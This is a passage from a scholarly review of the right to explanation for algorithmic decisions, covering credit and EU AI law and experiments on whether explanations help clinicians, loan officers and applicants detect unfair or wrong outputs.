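Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. An applicant who knows that her debts lowered her score by 18 points can pay them off and apply again. She can demand a correction if she learns that the bank has counted a debt she repaid last year, or campaign for a different rule if she learns that it counts postcodes.

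This interest is weighty only where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. Someone who dislikes a film recommender can ignore it, but few people can do without work, credit or the courts. Vredenburgh therefore holds that the right to an explanation does not apply when the stakes are low. That is hard to reconcile with the common claim that fairness matters most in low-stakes systems.

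The need for explanations is less obvious when people could have other evidence of unfairness. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, which had not led to complaints in earlier jobs. The test result was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm.

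Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. An applicant told that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably does not know that employers use such scores to judge trustworthiness, or that the scores are doubtful evidence of it. She needs the employer's reason for using the score, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, before she can see what is wrong with using it. To plan, people also need causal explanations, such as what generally helps borrowers repay, along with the rules the lender applies.

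The hardest part of the argument is how to make explanations both useful and affordable. A short explanation may be too crude to use, and a detailed one may be too difficult to read or too expensive to write for each person. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people apply them. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants began to receive notices that cited "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could phone a caseworker, who would tell them which form or signature was missing.

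Explaining a system's general rules is sometimes enough for people to contest its decisions. An Australian system looked for benefit fraud by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars between January and June and nothing afterwards, the system would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars for each of the year's 26 fortnights and issue a demand for repayment of benefits that the picker had correctly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

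That worked because one simple rule caused the error. If a network weighs 300 facts about each applicant, a general description of it may be wrong about the person reading it, as Rudin warned. Vredenburgh accepts that crude rules can create an illusion of understanding, and says the standard depends on what the institution hands out. An institution that imposes punishments or provides things people are entitled to may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply. When people compete for something, such as a job, more abstract explanations are enough, as long as they leave the competitors equally well placed. For punishments and entitlements, this view leads to much the same policy as Rudin's.

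Karlan and Kugelberg, by contrast, argue in *No right to an explanation* that the right does not exist for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. Some critics of the right, according to Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, worry that it would hold algorithms to a higher standard than the officials and companies that make the same decisions without them. The citizens' juries reasoned similarly. Vredenburgh's version avoids this double standard because it applies equally to human bureaucracies. But it would then place heavy demands on employers, who often reject applicants without giving a reason, and Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends in the labour market.

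### Reasons for refused credit

The law has gone furthest with credit. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for every adverse decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Because the duty is statutory, regulators can change how lenders comply, but only Congress can abolish it. Under American discrimination law, by contrast, an employer has to justify its hiring practices only after somebody has found evidence of a disparity. Vredenburgh thinks the difference makes sense if credit counts as an entitlement, because a single credit decision has higher stakes than one employer's decision about a job application.

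Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law makes an exception, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars spent years disputing whether this amounted to a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage.

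The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was in fact good. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, sets out what such a customer can demand. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must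 give that information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" rule out an unfaithful explanation, however reasonable it sounds. A company that relies on a post hoc method therefore needs to know whether the method describes its model correctly.

Article 22 would be easy to evade if a loan officer's brief glance were enough to stop a decision from counting as automated. The Court had already made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, is easier to invoke. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, borrowers can demand a clear explanation of a credit assessment that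 merely involves automated processing of their data.

Górski doubts that such rights help borrowers much. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria had earlier ruled that companies need only disclose how heavily each factor counts in general. A borrower rejected for her credit history could then be told that income makes up half the score. Even exact figures for her own case may mean nothing to her if she has no training. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies with the law without telling the borrower anything she can use.

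Górski would prefer lenders to justify their decisions as judges do. A judge argues from the facts and the law to a verdict, without having to describe the brain activity behind it, and a bank could argue in the same way from a borrower's finances and its lending rules. This justification would be easier to read than an account of what the model did, and it resembles Vredenburgh's normative explanation. But it cannot replace that account. A bank could justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debts when the decision depended on her postcode, and she would never find out. If the bank gave her both, she could check whether the reasons it offered were the ones it used.

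### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has four levels of risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and barely regulates minimal-risk systems. Limited-risk systems mostly have to be identified as AI, and high-risk systems carry most of the obligations. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists robot-assisted surgery and safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, along with software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers. The high-risk category therefore covers threats to people's rights as well as physical danger, and it includes hiring and credit, where complaints about fairness are most common.

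Article 13 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers, the organisations that use the systems, the information they need to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Neither article gives any rights to the person whose application the system rejects.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They have this right if a deployer based the decision on the system's output and it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. It also doesn't apply where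 other EU law already provides such a right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs explanations for loans.

| Use | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Explanation for the affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2 December 2027 | Article 86 |
| Consumer credit | 2 December 2027 | Consumer Credit Directive and GDPR |
| Emergency triage of patients | 2 December 2027 | Article 86 |
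| Safety of the electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | None under the Act |
| Surgical robots | 2 August 2028 | None under the Act |
| Film recommendations | Not covered | None under the Act |

Most of the uses listed in Annex III involve a decision about a particular person, which fits the fourth view well. Physical danger does not determine who gets an explanation under this scheme. Emergency triage and surgery can both kill a patient, but only triage is listed. The distinction between decisions about individuals and other decisions is not always clear, though. During a shortage, a grid controller may have to choose which districts lose power first. If it kept choosing poor ones, the residents would have a serious complaint about fairness but no right to an explanation under Article 86.

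The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these requirements would otherwise have applied from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products such as surgical robots.

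The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article may be hard to use before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The Act leaves a bigger gap for older systems. It will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if somebody significantly changes their design, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those that public authorities use. Read literally, the Act could let a company install a hiring system in November 2027, never redesign it, and never owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would still protect the applicant if the system made the decision alone.

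### What approval rates can show

Krishnan argued that people can detect discrimination from a system's outcomes, without an explanation of how it works. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans, and the bank approves 60 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second. The second group's approval rate is 70 per cent of the first's. Under a rule of thumb that the American employment regulator published in 1979, a ratio of 80 per cent or less counts as evidence of discrimination in hiring.

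An 18-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points in the gap, so 18 points is about eight standard deviations. A small lender with 50 applicants in each group could not be so sure, because the standard deviation would be nearly 10 points.

The bank might reply that the groups differ in their finances, and more figures can test that reply too.

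| | First group approved | Second group approved |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 560 of 800 (70%) | 308 of 440 (70%) |
| Irregular income | 40 of 200 (20%) | 112 of 560 (20%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

With these numbers, the bank approves people with the same kind of income at the same rate, and the whole gap arises because more of the second group have irregular incomes. The rule could still be unfair. For example, the bank might count only permanent jobs as steady, even though seasonal workers repay just as reliably. Repayment records could show this, but someone first has to know how the bank defines a steady income. Krishnan is right that statistics can reveal a disparity without an explanation, and they are probably the best way to find disparities. But judging whether a disparity is justified often requires some knowledge of the rule behind it.

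The figures help a refused applicant much less. The bank turned down 580 people from the second group. At the first group's rate, it would have approved 180 of them (31 per cent), but the table does not show whether she is one of the 180. Even equal rates would not prove that the bank treated her fairly, because, as Huang and Grote point out, a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual.

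Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, describe how this can happen. Two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Suppose each owes 4,000 euros and needs 60 points for approval. The model takes off 1 point per 1,000 euros for the first applicant and 2 for the second, which leaves them with 66 and 62. If each owed 2,000 euros more, their scores would be 64 and 58, and only the second would be refused. An accurate explanation would show the double penalty immediately. Approval rates would reveal it only once enough people near the threshold had applied, and only if somebody compared applicants with similar debts.

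Applicants cannot make such comparisons themselves, because each knows only her own result. The bank could if it knew each applicant's group, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The 2026 regulation widened an exception that lets organisations use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, but it explicitly imposes no duty to do so for systems that are not high-risk. Vredenburgh proposes that free experts collect the cases of many people like Behm and look for patterns. An expert who found one could then demand the reasons behind it, so the statistics would be used to decide when to ask for an explanation.

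### Changing the next decision or overturning the last

An applicant refused by a bank may want to know how to succeed next time, which computer scientists call recourse, or she may want to overturn the refusal. Huang and Grote show that these aims usually call for different explanations. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts. To contest the refusal, she may need to know whether the bank would have approved her if she had been younger or white. She cannot change her age or race, and the bank should not have counted them.

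An employer can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have got him the job, and leave out that being white would have too. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how far different data would have changed a result, but there are usually many such changes, and a company would rather mention experience than race. Sometimes only a combination of changes would alter the result. A woman who is not white, for example, might get an interview only if she were both white and a man. To rule out discrimination across k characteristics with two values each, somebody would have to check 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

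Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. An applicant who suspected that her postcode had counted against her could then enter another one and see whether the result changed. The idea is promising because it takes the choice of explanation away from the bank, but it would not uncover every kind of mistake. If the bank has recorded a debt that the applicant never had, she may find the error faster from a plain list of the data it used, which the Court's ruling already entitles her to ask for.

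Explanations for recourse can go out of date. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank tells an applicant that her account balance is too low, so she saves for two years and applies again. But in a complex model, the balance she needs may depend on her age. Even if the bank's statement was true at the time, she could follow it exactly and be refused again because she is now two years older.

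### Explanations from an interested party

A bank that explains a refusal has a reason to make the refusal look justified. Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes post hoc methods unsuitable for the purposes transparency laws assign them. The bank makes many choices in applying these methods, and an opaque model has no single correct explanation that an outsider could check the result against. The bank can pick a favorable explanation without lying, because each explanation may correctly answer a slightly different question.

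A dishonest lender can go further and manipulate the explanations to hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard cite experiments in which researchers did this with LIME and SHAP. Both methods generate artificial applicants, many of them implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In one technique, the lender trains a second model to recognise these applicants. Real applicants then get a score that depends on their ethnicity, while artificial ones get a score based on income. The resulting explanation shows that the lender relies on income.

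This trick would not fool anyone who compared approval rates among real applicants, which is a strong argument for Krishnan's approach. It would also fail with a points table, as long as an inspector could confirm that the lender uses the published table. Bordt and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to explanations that the decision-maker produces and nobody else can check. It is much weaker when the explanation goes to a regulator who can examine the model and choose the method. The same post hoc method may be useful to a bank's own engineers, who want to find out whether their model is unfair and have no reason to manipulate the explanation.

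### Whether people notice unfairness

Even an honest explanation protects people only if they can recognise the unfairness it reveals. Goyal and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Some participants worked with a model that was biased directly through a protected characteristic, and others with one that was biased through a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature correlated with that characteristic. Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the proxy bias. With both kinds of bias, explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased recommendations. Telling participants how the proxy was linked to the protected characteristic helped them recognise the proxy bias and make fairer decisions.

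This matters especially in lending, because a bank that wanted to discriminate would be unlikely to use ethnicity openly, and a bank that discriminated by accident would probably do so through postcodes or surnames. It also supports Vredenburgh's claim that people need more than the name of a factor. Someone who is told that their postcode lowered their score learns little from this unless they know which groups live where.

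*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, found that explanations affected whether people overrode an AI system but did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with the system's help, and the explanations highlighted the words it had relied on. When the highlighted words were clearly linked to gender and not to the job, participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, they followed the system, even when it made stereotyped mistakes. Participants apparently judged the system by whether the highlighted words looked like appropriate grounds for a decision, and a biased model can easily rely on words that look appropriate.

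In both experiments, the participants helped make decisions about other people. Someone who has just been refused a job or a loan has more reason to examine an explanation closely, but may have less time and knowledge, and no other cases to compare with their own. The results are therefore better evidence about loan officers and recruiters than about the people they turn down.

Explanations can also be worse for demographic minorities, according to earlier research reported by Popoola and Sheppard. Suppose a bank has 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, and explains its network's decisions using a simpler model that agrees with the network for 95 per cent of the majority and 80 per cent of the minority. The bank can truthfully report 93.5 per cent agreement overall, while one minority applicant in five gets an explanation based on a model that would have decided her case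 differently. A regulator can find this gap by measuring agreement separately for each group.

It is harder to find out whether people in different groups can use the explanations they receive. Two applicants may get equally accurate letters, but only one may understand the letter or know somebody who can help with an appeal. Popoola and Sheppard call equal ability to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness", and write that no existing metric measures it.

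## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

Loan officers, recruiters and doctors also have to understand explanations, because their job includes catching a system's mistakes before they harm anyone. The AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, and many writers on medicine ask for more. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that clinicians must understand the reasoning behind a recommendation as well as trust it. This assumes that someone who sees the reasoning will notice when it is wrong. If so, explanations make high-stakes decisions more reliable, as the first view claims. Otherwise, a hospital would do better to spend the money on trials, as London recommends.

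### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers compare the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. If the two together are more accurate than the person alone, the system's advice is useful. The person catches more errors than they add only if the two together are also more accurate than the system alone.

Two rates show where the result comes from: how often people follow advice when it is right, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a decision has two options and the system is right in a share a of cases. If people follow right advice at rate r and wrong advice at rate w, then

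accuracy together = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose a bank's network gives the right recommendation on 800 of 1,000 loan applications. The bank then adds well-written explanations, which its loan officers like.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' average trust in the network (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Right advice followed | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong advice followed | 80 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
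| Right decisions | 840 | 800 |

The officers' trust has risen and they follow the network more often, but they make 40 more mistakes and are now no more accurate than the network alone. The result would have looked like a success in a survey of the officers, which would have measured their trust but not their accuracy.

Explanations can also raise average accuracy without making anyone better at catching errors, by making people follow advice more often. This network is right four times as often as it is wrong, so explanations improve accuracy if they raise the rate at which people follow right advice by more than a quarter as much as the rate at which they follow wrong advice. For a network that is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is a nineteenth. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but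 the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who followed it more often was bound to do better.

### Everyday tools

People seldom want explanations from low-stakes software. In 2012, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon studied everyday programs that adapt to their users, such as recommenders. Their 21 interviewees mostly felt that reading an explanation wasn't worth the effort. In a second study, 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries.

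Those studies are small and predate chatbots. They don't necessarily contradict the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, in which most people wanted an explanation with every AI decision, because a person can believe that explanations should exist and still never open one. Survey respondents were giving their view on a principle, while the diaries recorded what people wanted while they were using a system.

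When people read explanations in low-stakes tools, the content may matter little. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals. Some saw real explanations and others saw empty ones, which were worded like reasons but gave no information, and both kinds produced similar levels of trust. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result casts some doubt on the claim that explanation serves trust where stakes are low, because a company that wants only trust could get it with an empty explanation.

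People can also trust a system too little. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews and paid them more for each correct answer. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their own. Accuracy was 55.5 per cent without the system's help and 53.9 per cent with it. When the two answers differed, participants kept their first answer 72 per cent of the time.

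Stubbornness cannot be the whole explanation. If the participants' errors were unrelated to the system's, switching to its answer in a random 28 per cent of disagreements would have raised their accuracy by eight or nine points. Either they switched in the wrong cases, or the two figures come from groups that already differed. In another 2023 experiment that Buijsman cites, He and colleagues linked this kind of under-reliance to people overestimating their own performance.

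Telling people how accurate a system is has only a small effect on how often they agree with it. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who were told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those who were told 60 per cent agreed 75 per cent of the time. Seeing how the model performed had a somewhat larger effect. After feedback, agreement settled at about 75 per cent for a model that had been right 55 per cent of the time, and at 85 to 90 per cent for one that had made no mistakes.

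### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

In the best-known test with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately included a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each participant read nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest x-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease.

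The clinicians had no AI for the first two cases. They later saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had biased. One biased model, for example, was more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73 per cent. The sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by more than 11 points without heat maps and about 9 points with them. That difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably protect the clinicians from the biased model's errors.

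The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a doctor who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model is using the bone to estimate age and basing its diagnosis on that age. Each clinician also saw the biased model only three times. A developer who looked at several hundred of these maps would probably have noticed the pattern, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues' view that such methods suit developers better than doctors at the bedside.

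Other experiments with heat maps have also been disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

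The problem is not specific to medicine. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Buijsman partly defends explanations. In several of the experiments he cites, people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do next, so the explanations may not have given them any understanding to use. That is a fair reason not to dismiss explanation in general, but it does not make the existing methods more useful to a hospital that has bought one.

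### Written explanations

Most of that evidence predates explanations written by language models, which are much easier to read than heat maps. Two newer experiments tested these written explanations on doctors. Both used versions of GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so their findings about readers will probably hold up longer than their findings about the AI.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, first tested 623 people who had no medical training. Each person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI got two of the 12 wrong. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the AI assisted them.

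| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly persuaded people. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The language model wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which sounds like a medical reason to someone without training. Written explanations persuaded people even when dermatologists rated them as poor.

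Persuasive explanations can still improve accuracy on average. With these figures, written explanations beat a bare prediction whenever the AI is right in more than about 58 per cent of cases, provided people keep responding the same way. But average accuracy counts all errors equally. Missing a melanoma can kill someone, while mistaking a harmless mole for one usually means an unnecessary appointment. AI assistance improved people's accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles but by only about 1 point on melanomas.

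Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without assistance, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

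The doctors' apparent resistance to errors should be treated with caution, because they were right only 11.5 per cent of the time and so had few correct answers to lose. The better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve the doctors' accuracy. Accuracy rose least with written explanations (17.7 points) and most with a bare prediction (25.8 points), though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did, however, make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

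Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI advice, and each of the others saw a different kind.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no AI |
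|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, which seems to have made radiologists think it covered every possibility. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis.

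Part of the gain came from better advice, because the AI diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason in steps, instead of 15. In the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 90 per cent with a bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is moderate evidence that such explanations lead to better diagnoses, and weak evidence that they help anyone catch errors. The AI alone did better than every group of radiologists.

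When people see the AI's advice may matter as much as the explanation. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the advice before they had made their own decision. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points, though this figure is rough because each group had only about 20 doctors. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors most if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. In both cases, people may have clung to whichever idea came first. If so, seeing the advice first improves accuracy when the system diagnoses better than the doctor, but makes doctors less likely to catch its errors.

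### When errors are rare

A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but people may also stop looking for them. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Buijsman reports that recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material.

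Experience helped recruiters who had the worse system but hurt those who had the better one, because experienced recruiters thought more independently, which helps only if the system is often wrong. The experiment did not test explanations, but it points to a limit on all of them, which is that they cannot help recruiters who have stopped reading them.

The time it takes to find an error also gives people a reason to stop reading explanations. If a recruiter needs two minutes to read each one, she will read for about 13 minutes for every error she could find when the system is right 85 per cent of the time, and for more than three hours when it is right 99 per cent of the time. The incentive to check is therefore weakest with the most reliable systems, which are the ones a careful organisation would choose for high-stakes work.

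Training people to use AI does not necessarily fix this. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled badly gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants who worked without it. Those who had received brief training in using it did 29 per cent worse, and those who had not did 16 per cent worse. Current models would probably handle that problem better, but they still answer harder problems badly, and those answers are worded just as confidently.

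Explanations may slow this loss of vigilance. In 2024 Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied answers either with or without explanations. People who got only answers relied on the chatbot more from the start, and they continued to do so after its answers became worse.

### Where explanations have helped

With a puzzle, unlike an x-ray, a person can follow the explanation and see whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in a 2023 study in which an AI suggested an exit and could also mark the route to it. Tracing a marked route is much quicker than solving a hard maze, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong. People followed wrong advice on hard mazes less often when the route was marked. Buijsman cites this study and a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues as cases in which researchers designed explanations to make checking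 easier and overall performance improved.

An explanation seems to help when a person can check it with less effort than solving the problem would take. Heat maps don't meet this condition because, as Ghassemi and colleagues noted, the doctor still has to guess. The phrase "irregular border" doesn't meet it for a layperson, who can see the border but doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

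Checking also takes time. A doctor planning treatment for next month can look up the study that a recommendation relies on, but a nurse who hears an alarm has to act right away. Control room operators and air traffic controllers often have even less time.

The person also needs information that the model lacks, which the doctors who objected to the asthma rule had. Xu and colleagues found that people outperformed the AI mainly on pictures with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. A person who has only the same information as the system, and uses it less well, will usually make things worse by overriding the system.

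The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had enough time and medical knowledge, but they still missed the bias because they weren't given a reason they could check. It would have been easy to reject "This patient probably has pneumonia because she is 84", but they saw only a coloured patch on a bone, which was harder to reject. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study likewise noticed a biased proxy only after being told what it stood for.

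These conditions come from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are best treated as a hypothesis that fits the results. Researchers could test its prediction that the same doctors will catch more of the same model's errors if its explanations name a cause in words the doctors can check against the patient's record.

### The FDA's test for software that advises clinicians

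American law already contains something close to the first of these conditions. Under a 2016 act of Congress, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the criteria in non-binding guidance. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January.

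The guidance recommends that developers tell clinicians what patient information the software uses, how the method works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything unusual or missing in the patient's data. None of this requires a model that is interpretable by design. The method can use machine learning and be a trade secret.

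But a general description is not always enough. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The program fails the test because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Identifying those variables amounts to giving a local explanation.

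The FDA also holds that software for urgent, critical decisions cannot meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything and because people over-rely on automated advice more when they are in a hurry. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, no matter how well its output is explained. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, which leaves developers unsure which software it covers.

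Two other rules, which Congress wrote years before the experiments, are consistent with the experiments' results. Software that advises patients or their carers is always a device, so offering explanations does not exempt a mole-checking app for the public from regulation. Explanations also do not exempt software that analyses medical images, such as the models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

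A product that fails the test can still be legal, but it falls under the FDA's rules for devices, which can require the developer to show that it is safe and effective. Some advisory software can therefore avoid FDA oversight by giving an explanation that users can review, while for urgent decisions the law relies on oversight alone. The approach to urgent decisions is close to the third view, because it gives people who must decide in seconds a tested system without assuming that they will check its reasoning.

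The FDA may move further in this direction. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says that, under the paper's approach, the FDA would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The business lobby's letter broadly supports this approach.

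The 2026 guidance focuses on the information clinicians receive and asks for too little evidence that they can use it, saying only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had time to look at heat maps that showed the model's flaw, but their accuracy still fell by about 9 points. A developer could test the criterion directly by including wrong recommendations in a trial and counting how many of them clinicians override, with and without the explanation.

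## Whether causal knowledge makes a system more reliable

The doctors could object to the asthma rule because they knew why asthmatics had survived. Such cases make it plausible that high-stakes systems need causal understanding, as the first view holds. But people who ask for it may want to know what in the model caused an output, what causes the outcome in the world, or what would happen if somebody intervened. An explanation method that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

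### What a feature attribution answers

Suppose a bank phones borrowers to offer help when it thinks they may miss payments. Of its 1,000 borrowers, 200 have unstable finances. The bank phones all 200 and nobody else.

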